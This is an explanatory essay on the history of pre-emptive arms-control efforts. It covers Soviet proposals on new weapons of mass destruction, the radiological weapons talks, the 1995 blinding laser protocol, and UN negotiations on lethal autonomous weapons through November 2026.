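In September 1975, a month after the identical drafts on environmental warfare, Gromyko asked the General Assembly to take up a much broader ban. The Soviet Union's *Request for the Inclusion of an Additional Item in the Agenda* (1975) contained a draft agreement that would bar parties from developing or manufacturing new types of weapons of mass destruction. Instead of listing these weapons, the draft had only a note in brackets, "to be specified through negotiations on the subject". If new kinds appeared later, the parties would negotiate to add them.

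The following year, Soviet experts proposed that the ban cover weapons of mass destruction based on physical, chemical or biological principles not yet used in any such weapon when the agreement entered into force. Improved versions of existing weapons would not count. Their examples included rays that would affect the blood, low-frequency sound that would damage internal organs or change behaviour, and genetic weapons that would interfere with heredity. In 1977 the Soviet Union added an annex that listed radiological weapons, particle beams, infrasound and electromagnetic radiation, but the ban would still cover types the annex did not name.

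This definition had two uncertain parts. To decide whether a weapon was new, governments would have to agree on which principles existing weapons used, including weapons they kept secret. They would also have to decide, before anyone had built or tested the weapon, whether it could cause mass destruction. The 1963 resolution on orbital weapons did not define "weapons of mass destruction", and the best available definition was from a UN commission in 1948. It covered atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable destructive effect. Bulgaria argued that this was a list of examples and was unsuitable for a treaty.

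Western governments replied that a ban had to cover an identified weapon so that its scope would be definite and compliance could be checked. Britain called the problem "apparently limitless". It argued that the supposed new weapons either belonged to categories that other treaties or negotiations already covered or depended on science that needed many more years of research. A vague new category could also complicate the talks on chemical weapons. Britain preferred that the UN consider scientific developments as they arose.

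Poland and Bulgaria answered that states should not wait until a weapon was being designed, because the ban was meant to keep it from reaching that stage. The General Assembly avoided choosing between the two approaches. In both 1977 and 1978, it adopted an Eastern European resolution for a general treaty and a Western one for separate treaties on weapons as states identified them.

### The radiological weapons draft

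Radiological weapons, which would spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, were the first real test of the Western approach. According to the United Nations disarmament yearbook (1985), nobody was known to have any. The Geneva committee had concluded in 1970 that such warfare had little practical significance. But nuclear power was producing more radioactive material every year, in more countries, and in 1976 the United States suggested a treaty.

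The two powers negotiated privately from 1977 and presented a joint proposal on 10 July 1979. The Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Fortieth Meeting* (1979) contains their explanations. They defined a radiological weapon as a device, or radioactive material, "specifically designed" to cause harm by spreading radiation from radioactive decay. Parties could not develop, produce, stockpile, possess or use one. Adrian Fisher, the American delegate, said the definition had been a major challenge because radioactive materials have so many harmless uses. A separate paragraph therefore banned spreading any other radioactive material to cause harm, such as scattering spent reactor fuel to make an area impassable. The proposal explicitly excluded nuclear explosives. Like ENMOD, it relied on a committee of experts and the Security Council to deal with suspected violations.

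Both delegations hoped to send a finished treaty to the General Assembly that autumn, but the talks continued until 1992. Some states wanted the treaty to include commitments on nuclear disarmament. Sweden wanted it to ban attacks on civilian nuclear installations, which, unlike radiological weapons, existed in large numbers. Sweden's proposal gained support after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad in June 1981, but other governments thought the proposal would delay a simple treaty. Delegates separated the question of attacks from that of radiological weapons, recombined them in 1984 and separated them again in 1987. Zaleski reports that by 1992 they had not agreed on the scope of the treaty or on what counted as a radiological weapon.

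In 1979 a larger Committee on Disarmament, with a rotating chair, also replaced the negotiating body that the United States and the Soviet Union had chaired together. The two powers therefore had less influence over the other members than in 1976. They also had less reason to use it together after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December worsened their relations. Military interest in the weapon was low too, because contamination would slow the attacker's own troops and radiation would take too long to disable enemy soldiers. The weapon was therefore easy to renounce, but governments also lost little by holding up the treaty to pursue something they wanted more.

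### What UN members still vote on

Belarus has sponsored a General Assembly resolution on new weapons of mass destruction since 1996. It mostly follows the Western approach, asking the Conference on Disarmament (the Geneva body's current name) to keep the subject under review and, when necessary, recommend negotiations on "identified types" of weapon. In November 2026, 177 states voted for the latest version in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to The Minsk Times' *UN adopted Belarus’ resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD*.

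Belarus still supports the original idea of a universal treaty that would ban such weapons before anyone could produce them (Belskaya, 2026, *Statement by Permanent Representative of Belarus L.Belskaya at Plenary Meeting*). But the Conference has not completed a treaty since the 1990s, and its members have struggled even to agree on what to discuss.

The UN General Assembly adopted a separate resolution, *Radiological weapons* (2023), by 164 votes to 4 with 13 abstentions. It urged the Conference to begin negotiations in 2024 on a ban on the use of radiological weapons by states. This would be narrower than the 1979 proposal, which also banned development and possession.

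### Whether states can ban an open class

Western delegates argued, in effect, that states can ban a weapon early if they can name it, but not an open class of weapons they have yet to identify. The treaties of the 1970s do not fit this rule very well. ENMOD covers any technique for manipulating natural processes, including techniques nobody has invented, and its list of phenomena gives only examples. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 covers biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" if they have no peaceful justification. When Soviet experts raised the danger of genetic weapons in 1976, the American delegation replied that this convention already covered recombinant DNA, a technique that biologists had developed only after negotiators finished the text. The Americans meant to show that a general ban was unnecessary, but their reply also showed that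 open wording can work. States also failed to ban radiological weapons, even though these had a name and a detailed definition.

A ban on an open class of weapons, including ones not yet invented, needs a boundary people can recognise without knowing the particular weapon. "Biological agent" and "natural process" provide that boundary, even if lawyers dispute borderline cases, but "new scientific principle" only rules out weapons based on known principles. ENMOD was also easier to agree on because it bans only hostile use, so nobody has to decide whether a laboratory studying rainfall is preparing for war. The general ban would have covered development, where civilian and military research often look the same.

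The Soviet argument for acting early was stronger than the Soviet drafts. Soviet delegates said it was harder to remove weapons from arsenals than to ban those that did not yet exist, and the history of chemical weapons supports this. The same committee was discussing chemical weapons in 1976, when both powers had large stocks, and much of the argument was about how to verify their destruction. States did not sign a treaty until 1993, and the last declared stocks were not destroyed until 2023. Britain's preference for waiting did no harm with the rays and sound weapons on the Soviet lists, because they never became weapons of mass destruction. But if one of them had worked, some state might have owned it before the UN had identified it as a problem.

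Acting early would still not have solved the problem of verification. The Soviet draft provided for consultation and complaints to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, but not for inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention had the same weakness. While Soviet diplomats were proposing to outlaw genetic weapons, the Soviet Union was secretly violating that convention with a large biological weapons programme, and its scientists were using genetic engineering to make diseases more dangerous.

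## The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons

In October 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already advertising one and the US Army was about to buy a laser that could also cause permanent blindness, but no army had used such weapons widely. The convention works by consensus, so any party could have blocked the ban, and the United States still opposed it in January 1995. The Defense Department changed its position three weeks before the conference that adopted the text.

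### Sweden, the Red Cross and the expert meetings

Armies use lasers to measure the distance to a target and to guide weapons onto it. The same beams can damage an eye beyond repair, because its lens focuses them onto the retina. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996) wrote that some battlefield lasers could permanently blind a person from up to a kilometre away, or from several kilometres if the person was using binoculars. She was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which did much of the work for the ban.

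Sweden first proposed restricting these weapons in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The governments that drafted the convention later that decade rejected the idea. They disagreed about whether blinding a soldier caused unnecessary suffering, which the law of war forbids, and they feared restrictions on their other lasers, as Watts explains in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015). Sweden tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986. A few interested states objected. Most of the others had never heard of the weapons and took them for science fiction.

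The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between June 1989 and April 1991. Laser and eye specialists studied what the weapons could do. Surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. The last meeting included 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity. Participants disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding, but a large majority wanted a specific rule and suggested a new protocol to the convention.

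In 1993 France and other parties asked for a conference to review the convention because they wanted stricter rules on landmines. Most did not want a second subject to distract from that, but Sweden kept pressing until the request left room for other proposals. The ICRC's draft would have banned blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon, but several countries would accept only a rule about lasers. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol. Britain worried that soldiers who blinded someone by accident might be accused of doing it deliberately. Only the United States opposed any protocol. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits".

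### The American change of policy

That spring, two products made the weapon harder to dismiss. At an arms fair in South-East Asia, the Chinese company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber". Its sales leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes as a major application. The US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a laser that fitted on an M16 rifle. The manufacturer said it was for jamming optical equipment, but it could blind people up to a kilometre away, and an Army legal review had not ruled out using it that way.

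In May the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, some of them dormant. The report prompted a high-level review in the Defense Department. In July, 51 members of Congress signed a letter asking for a change of policy. By September Human Rights Watch had identified six more programmes. It also reported that the Army had sent two laser systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the 1991 Gulf War without using them, and that American military lawyers considered deliberate blinding lawful.

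On 1 September, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that his department prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations on a ban. He also called other laser systems "absolutely vital" to the American military.

Doswald-Beck gives much of the credit to public pressure, in which her organisation played a large part. But the new policy also suited American military interests. It protected every kind of laser US forces relied on, and it might keep a cheap weapon away from their enemies. The ICRC estimated that a mass-produced blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and Norinco's leaflet suggested that the United States would not be the only seller. When the Defense Department cancelled the Army's rifle-mounted laser that October, it said it hoped to stop the proliferation of "a new and dangerous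 weapon".

### Four half-days in Vienna

The review conference opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995. Because landmines were its main business, the German chairman of the laser committee, Ambassador Hoffmann, set aside only four half-day sessions. China had not said whether it would support a protocol, but at the first session its delegate said he was ready to negotiate.

The definition of the banned weapon came largely from Perry's announcement. A few of the states most concerned settled the other disputed articles privately on 3 October and told the rest that no other wording was possible. Fifteen governments supported the text but said they would have liked a stricter one. The conference adopted the text on 13 October.

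The delegates failed to agree on landmines at the same session, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The same governments negotiated both issues under the same consensus rule, so the rule cannot explain why they agreed on lasers but not on landmines. Many armies had large stocks of mines and had planned for decades to use them, whereas a ban on blinding lasers required the United States to cancel one purchase.

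### What the protocol prohibits

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits parties from using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness" to "unenhanced vision". The ban applies whether blinding is a weapon's "sole combat function" or only one of several. Parties also may not transfer such weapons to anyone.

The phrase about combat functions settled an argument over the word "specifically". The American delegation thought the word included lasers that had other functions besides blinding. The French delegation took it to mean "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". At the ICRC's urging, the delegates wrote the American interpretation into the text.

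"Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye, or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. "Permanent blindness" is an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to visual acuity below 20/200 using both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200 feet. The United States had proposed 20/400, which would have required a more severe injury. An eye specialist told delegates that neither figure suited laser wounds, because acuity measures blurring and a laser destroys parts of the retina. Some delegations insisted on a number anyway, and one said its weapons designers needed one.

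| Device or activity | Position under the protocol |
|---|---|
| Laser designed to blind permanently, even as one function among several | Use and transfer banned |
| Range-finder or target designator that blinds someone by accident | Lawful, but the state must take all feasible precautions |
| Dazzler, which blinds temporarily | Lawful |
| Laser used against cameras or other sensors | Lawful, even if it incidentally causes blindness |
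| Laser weapon designed to kill | Lawful |
| Developing, producing or storing a blinding laser | Not covered |

The protocol is least clear about binoculars. It permits the use of lasers against optical equipment, which includes binoculars, but a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person using them and leaves the glass undamaged. Doswald-Beck argues that the exception covers only incidental injuries, and that blinding someone through binoculars is deliberate. Her reading fits the purpose of the ban, but a state could answer that the protocol's definition protects only unenhanced vision.

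Dazzlers raise a similar problem because, as Doswald-Beck points out, any laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. Whether the protocol bans a laser therefore depends on what its designer intended, which an outsider can rarely establish by examining the device.

Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four states objected that a production ban would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Austria proposed a clause requiring parties to consult one another about compliance problems, but the committee ran out of time for that too. The protocol therefore has no procedure for checking whether parties obey it.

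### Parties and compliance

The protocol needed 20 ratifications and entered into force on 30 July 1998. It had 110 parties in July 2024, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. The parties include the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Watts counted 104 parties in 2015, when Egypt, Iran, Syria, North Korea and South Korea were among the states that had not joined.

The ICRC slightly overstated the case when it called the 1995 ban the first since 1868 on a weapon that no army had yet deployed, in a press release reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). British warships carried a "Laser Dazzle Sight" in the early 1980s, which Doswald-Beck counts as a blinding laser, although the British government spoke only of temporary effects. Ratnasabapathy's *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (1995) reports the ICRC's own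 account of an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War who was blinded by a flash from an Iraqi bunker while looking through a range-finder. An ordinary military laser could have caused the same injury.

*Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof 2015) reports that, as of November 2015, no party had violated the protocol and no state had used a permanently blinding laser in armed conflict. The best-known accusations since then concern lesser injuries. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to American aircrew, and in 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coast guard laser had temporarily blinded sailors. China denied both accusations. Even if accurate, they would not by themselves show a breach, because the protocol does not ban temporary blinding.

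This is a good record, though it is hard to tell how much of it is due to the protocol. Human Rights Watch thinks stigma has restrained even states outside the protocol. Armies may also have had little use for the weapon.

### The dispute over autonomous weapons

The protocol became a favourite example for people who want to ban a technology early. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition founded in 2013, took it as one of its models, according to Goose's *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also cites it.

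*Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch memorandum to diplomats discussing autonomous weapons under the same convention, makes the fullest case for comparing those weapons with blinding lasers. It argues that both offend public conscience, threaten civilians, and could spread to armed groups and repressive governments. In both cases, governments also disagreed about whether existing law was enough and worried that a ban would hamper useful technology. Lasers kept improving after 1995 in guided weapons and eye surgery, so Human Rights Watch concludes that states can ban one application without obstructing the rest.

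Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, replied that these similarities are not what made the ban possible. Drawing on her own study of past bans and one by Sean Watts, another law professor, she listed twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. Blinding lasers met many of them. States knew exactly what they were giving up, the definition was narrow, and dazzlers could often do the same job. In her assessment, autonomous weapons clearly met only one, an active public campaign. Armies already used some of them, valued their speed and ability to operate where people could not survive, and did not agree on which systems a ban would cover.

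Watts puts most weight on military value, especially whether a weapon can reach enemies that other weapons cannot. Incendiary weapons can reach troops in bunkers, and states have refused to ban their use against soldiers. States have also resisted limits on aircraft and submarines. A blinding laser offers no such advantage because, like a rifle, it needs a direct line of sight. It also causes wounds that doctors cannot treat, and Watts finds that such weapons are easier to ban. In *Autonomous weapons* (2016), Watts applied the same criteria to autonomous weapons and judged a widely ratified treaty unlikely in the near future, mainly because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. Brennan and Buchanan expected such uncertainty to make agreement easier. Watts's view seems more realistic for weapons, since a government unsure of a weapon's value can keep the option open by refusing to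 sign.

Human Rights Watch anticipated part of this objection. It accepted that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, but argued that this made a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent. Crootof points out that although this is a reason to want a ban, it doesn't make states any more likely to accept one.

A better reply is that cheap weapons spread, so the first country to have them will not keep its advantage for long. The ICRC's experts estimated in 1991 that rich countries would have blinding lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. This argument appeals to the interests of the leading states and probably helped persuade the United States. The argument is weaker for a weapon that could decide a war before other countries copy it.

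The critics' lists also rely partly on hindsight. Blinding lasers already needed a line of sight when Sweden first raised the subject in 1973, yet the ban took another 22 years. Watts himself groups them with submarines as weapons whose early regulation states resisted. Negotiators wrote the narrow definition that Crootof admires, and the problems with binoculars and dazzlers show that it is less clear than she suggests. Diplomats might likewise find a narrower definition of the autonomous weapons they want to ban.

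Negotiators on autonomous weapons would face a difficulty that the laser negotiators did not, because the disputed feature, the ability to choose and attack targets without human intervention, is also much of the weapons' military appeal. An army can give up deliberate blinding and still use lasers for range-finding and targeting, which are mainly what it wants them for.

The two sides are closer on what to do next. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, written later with a Harvard law clinic, accepts that no single treaty is a complete model and proposes borrowing elements from several. Crootof favours regulation, ideally through a new framework convention with protocols on subjects such as accountability and proliferation. As a fallback, she supported Human Rights Watch's proposal for a formal expert group under the existing convention. The convention's parties agreed in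 2016 to set up the group.

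## Autonomous weapons talks from 2013 to September 2026

In September 2026, after twelve years of meetings on the subject among parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an expert group in Geneva agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons and a list of elements for a future instrument. The text is not binding, and the group reached consensus only after the United States and Russia pressed to remove safeguards that many other delegations wanted to keep.

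### From Heyns's report to the expert group

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, brought the issue to the Human Rights Council in April 2013. He asked every country to stop testing, producing and using "lethal autonomous robotics" until states had agreed on rules for them. He doubted that machines could reliably tell civilians from fighters, and questioned whether a machine should decide to kill anyone even if it could tell them apart.

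That November the parties to the conventional weapons convention agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts the following spring. This moved the subject to a forum that covers armed conflict but not policing. Three informal meetings followed, none with the power to draft rules. In December 2016 the convention's review conference created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all parties. Its first session, planned for August 2017, was cancelled because several states had not paid their contributions, so the group first met in November 2017.

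In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which SIPRI reprinted in its yearbook. Among other things, the group agreed that the law of war applies fully to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should not treat machines as if they were people. Governments could accept these principles whether they wanted a treaty or opposed one.

By the 2021 review conference, many states wanted to start negotiating, and Human Rights Watch (2021) was already suggesting that they negotiate elsewhere, through the General Assembly or an independent process. The conference could not agree on a negotiating mandate. Instead, it gave the group ten more days of meetings in 2022 to consider proposals and work out possible measures by consensus (United Nations, *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2022). At the first 2022 session,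 shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia blocked the agenda, so delegates could only talk informally.

The group's 2023 report, summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), gave more detail on how states should keep such weapons within the law, including by limiting their targets and where and for how long they operate. In November 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". "Instrument" could mean a treaty, as some states wanted, or a political declaration.

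Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024, gave delegates a draft, and they began arguing over its wording. This seemed to achieve little at first. After the August 2024 session, Varella (2024) wrote in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* that the group could hardly be further from a meaningful outcome. In den Bosch issued revised versions in November 2024, May 2025, December 2025 and June 2026.

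### Votes in the General Assembly

Austria and other supporters of a treaty also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The table shows the votes in the Assembly's disarmament committee, which considers each resolution before the full Assembly does.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
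| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The first resolution asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The second led to consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025, which 96 countries attended. Delegates could discuss human rights, policing and the risk of armed groups acquiring the weapons, which the Geneva talks had mostly not covered. The third called on the convention's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

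None of these resolutions started treaty negotiations in New York. Many of their supporters still preferred Geneva, because the main military powers take part there. The vote totals barely changed over the three years, but the United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the third.

### Whether the weapons already existed

When Heyns wrote his report, several armed forces already had weapons that chose their own targets in some sense. Israel's Harpy, a drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. The person who launches it decides to attack radars in that area but does not choose which one. By 2015 at least 30 countries also had defensive systems that could fire at incoming missiles or shells on their own, with a person supervising.

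Governments that owned such systems usually called them automatic, or pointed out that a human supervised them, and said that autonomous weapons did not exist yet. Russia told the expert group in 2017 that the lack of working examples was the main problem in the discussion. Supporters of a ban also had a reason to talk about future weapons, because they would have lost support if the ban had covered missile defences already in service.

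The technology then spread to small, cheap drones. In 2021 a UN panel reported that the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone, had hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, and that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drone had chosen a target by itself, and its manufacturer denied that it worked that way.

In Ukraine, jamming gave both sides a practical reason to add autonomy to their drones. A drone that loses contact with its pilot a few hundred metres from a tank will miss unless software can steer it the rest of the way. Most commonly, the pilot has already chosen the tank. In 2023 a Ukrainian company said its drones had also found and attacked targets without a pilot, on a small scale.

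The Israeli magazine *+972* reported that AI software used by the Israeli military in Gaza recommended people as bombing targets, and that officers approved some recommendations within seconds. The military disputed this account. The software was not an autonomous weapon under the usual definitions because a human made the final decision, even if the approval was close to a formality.

Sources still differed in 2026 on how far lethal autonomous weapons had progressed. In March, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) described them as "not yet in widespread development". In September, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), a news agency report in The Express Tribune, stated that countries were already developing and using weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. Both may be right, because some countries can use a weapon before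 its development is widespread.

These weapons are also much harder to monitor than bombs in orbit. Small companies can build them from commercial parts, and a drone that waits for a pilot's approval can look exactly like one that does not, since the difference may be a software setting. None of the drafts provided for inspections.

### The definition of September 2026

The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Liu (2025) had expected disagreement over the definition and over human control to prevent consensus.

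The September report keeps most of this description but makes two main changes. It adds that the engagement must result in loss of life, and it replaces "functionally integrated combination" with a combination "operating together". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! article by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, argues that the second change matters more than the chair admitted. Under the old wording, a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to function. A missile battery can fire without a weather report, so the weather station was not part of it. The new wording could include a shifting network of sensors and computers, some of which feed data to a weapon only occasionally. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that nobody regards as a weapon. Sari does not think this is necessarily a flaw, but it is unclear whether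 the delegates intended it.

On 4 September, before the group adopted the definition, in den Bosch read out how delegates had understood it. They took it to depend on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. The blinding-laser protocol, by contrast, depends on design. He also explained that officers who pick out a particular enemy formation in advance have chosen the target themselves. But if they tell the system to attack a category, such as any tank it finds in a valley, the system still decides which tank to hit, and the definition covers it.

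On this reading, the Harpy seems to qualify as an autonomous weapon, since it selects among radars and can kill the people operating them. If so, autonomous weapons existed before the talks began. But this is a working definition, which states can change later.

A broad definition was probably easier for governments to accept because it has so few consequences. A government would have examined the same words more suspiciously if it had expected them to determine which of its weapons it had to scrap.

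### Two tiers

Since about 2021, most proposals have followed a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict how they use the rest. This way, states would not have to decide whether autonomy in weapons is acceptable in general, and navies could keep their missile defences.

The first tier of the December draft prohibits using autonomous weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, cannot distinguish between soldiers and civilians, or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war. States also may not use an autonomous weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as that law requires, or direct any autonomous weapon at civilians. Under the draft, states are to refrain from making, buying, storing or transferring systems that cannot comply, except a few for training or developing countermeasures.

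Nearly everything the first tier prohibits is already illegal. Supporters replied that it is still useful to spell out how old rules apply to a new weapon, particularly in the clause about effects that nobody can anticipate. An army that fields a system it does not understand would find it harder to claim afterwards that the law was unclear. That is a reasonable argument for the clause, but states that opposed new law could accept the first tier because it added so little to existing law.

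The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which none of the states' drafts that year contained. The ICRC could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also feared that police forces and armed groups would acquire the weapons. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* (2025), by the British campaign group Article 36, had already called the omission of such a ban important but unlikely to change soon.

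### Human judgement and limits on use

The second tier of the December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates had argued over these words for years. Campaigners wanted "meaningful human control", while American officials preferred "judgement", because a commander can exercise judgement in planning an attack without controlling the weapon after launch.

The draft then listed what states should do to meet the requirement:

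- Put each system under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal questions and giving due regard to ethics.
- Limit the types of target, how long the system operates, the area it covers and the number of attacks it may make on its own.
- Make sure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, for example by learning during an operation.
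- Make sure that people can switch it off in time, or that it disables itself.
- Keep it inside a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The limits on time and area matter because a commander's information goes out of date. An officer who sends a drone to attack radars in a stretch of desert for twenty minutes may know that no civilians are there. If the drone can search for a week, civilians may move in during that time. The draft set no maximum time or area, so each state would have decided for itself what was appropriate.

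The limit on targets addresses a similar problem. In the ICRC's example, a civilian bus carries soldiers for a day and then returns to civilian use. An army may lawfully attack the bus while the soldiers are using it, but an autonomous weapon might strike after they have left. A tank or a warship stays a military target, so the ICRC wanted states to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature.

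Other sections covered the period before and after use. States should review whether a new or modified weapon is legal, test it in realistic conditions, train its operators and reduce bias in its data. They should also guard against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Responsibility stays with people, and states must be able to investigate incidents. Each state would carry out these checks on itself.

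### What the group dropped

The chair circulated a draft of the final report in July. It no longer restricted the weapons to military targets, but it required their targeting functions to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC considered the draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations and urged states to preserve it.

The last session began on 31 August. On 3 September, in den Bosch removed the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful systems. In a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while the weaker "should" might have undermined duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the new text a "possible landing zone" but warned that further cuts would put the whole package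 at risk.

Further cuts came the next day. The *Washington Post* reported on 26 September that American and Russian diplomats had made extensive changes in a closed session, with UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a summary for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that the two countries had each brought in about ten lawyers and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

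| Provision in the drafts | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Use only against military objects | Removed by July 2026 |
| No making or transferring of systems that cannot comply with the law | Removed by the chair on 3 September |
| Predictable and reliable operation | Deleted on the last day, according to the *Post* |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Deleted on the last day, according to the *Post* |
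| Human review of targets identified by AI before a strike | Deleted on the last day, according to the *Post* |
| No significant change of mission by the system itself | Missing from the final report, according to France |
| Legal review of modified systems | Missing from the final report, according to France |

Statements at an official meeting the following week support much of the *Post*'s account. Austria's delegate complained of deleted paragraphs and of fundamental last-minute changes by a few delegations, which the delegate did not name. Panama's delegate said the report lacked ethical considerations and practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. In den Bosch maintained that the report still specified how people exercise both. American and Turkish delegates now spoke of "control and human judgment" instead of "human judgement and control". In the new order, "human"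 describes only the judgement, so lawyers may argue over whether the control must also be human.

The American deletions covered safeguards similar to those in the US Defense Department's own 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, according to the *Post*. In June 2026 President Trump had ordered the department to update that directive within 90 days, and it had not published a new version by late September. American diplomats may not have wanted to endorse language at the UN that their government was about to revise.

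On Friday evening, Robert in den Bosch proposed that delegates "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The official date of adoption is therefore 4 September, although news agencies reported the agreement on Saturday the 5th.

### Where governments stood in September 2026

Russia opposed new rules most openly. According to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said that existing law was enough and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Russia accepted that humans must keep control over the weapons but wanted each state to decide how. It also wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion.

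The United States praised the definition and the paragraphs on human judgement, but asked for several more years of work, with more meetings and separate subgroups for legal and technical questions. It did not rule out an instrument. The Congressional Research Service notes that American policy does not prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons. A long technical process would leave the United States free to continue under that policy.

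China's position has been less clear. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban might not have covered any weapon that anyone wanted to build. For example, a weapon met the definition only if nobody could stop it once it had started. In September 2026 China supported developing rules within the convention and called for a mutually acceptable mandate, but did not mention a treaty.

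India, whose ambassador had chaired the expert group for its first two years, wanted to continue deliberations and warned against stigmatising new technologies. Israel has long argued that existing law is sufficient and that autonomy can make attacks more accurate. Türkiye joined the consensus in September but stated for the record that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

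Most states wanted a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states in favour of a binding instrument and 76 ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. Of those 76, 70 were parties to the convention, a majority of its 128 parties. The organisation campaigns for a treaty, but it bases its counts on public statements. France and Germany had joined Brazil's 2025 statement calling for negotiations, though France told the September meeting that it would accept another mandate if consensus required it.

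All 76 had endorsed earlier versions of the text, before the last-day deletions. Most of the treaty's supporters still wanted to go ahead with the remaining text. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), criticised the final report for leaving out much of the group's progress but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The ICRC had already asked states to begin negotiating in 2027.

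The report recommended that the review conference in November endorse the elements and decide, again by consensus, what the group should do next. Austria argued that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve any of the remaining disputes. Panama proposed that if the parties chose such a mandate, the group should meet for no more than five days.

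## The November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons and why the talks stalled

The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. It ended before dawn on 21 November, when the parties gave their expert group two more years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty, although nearly a hundred states were willing to.

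### The rival plans

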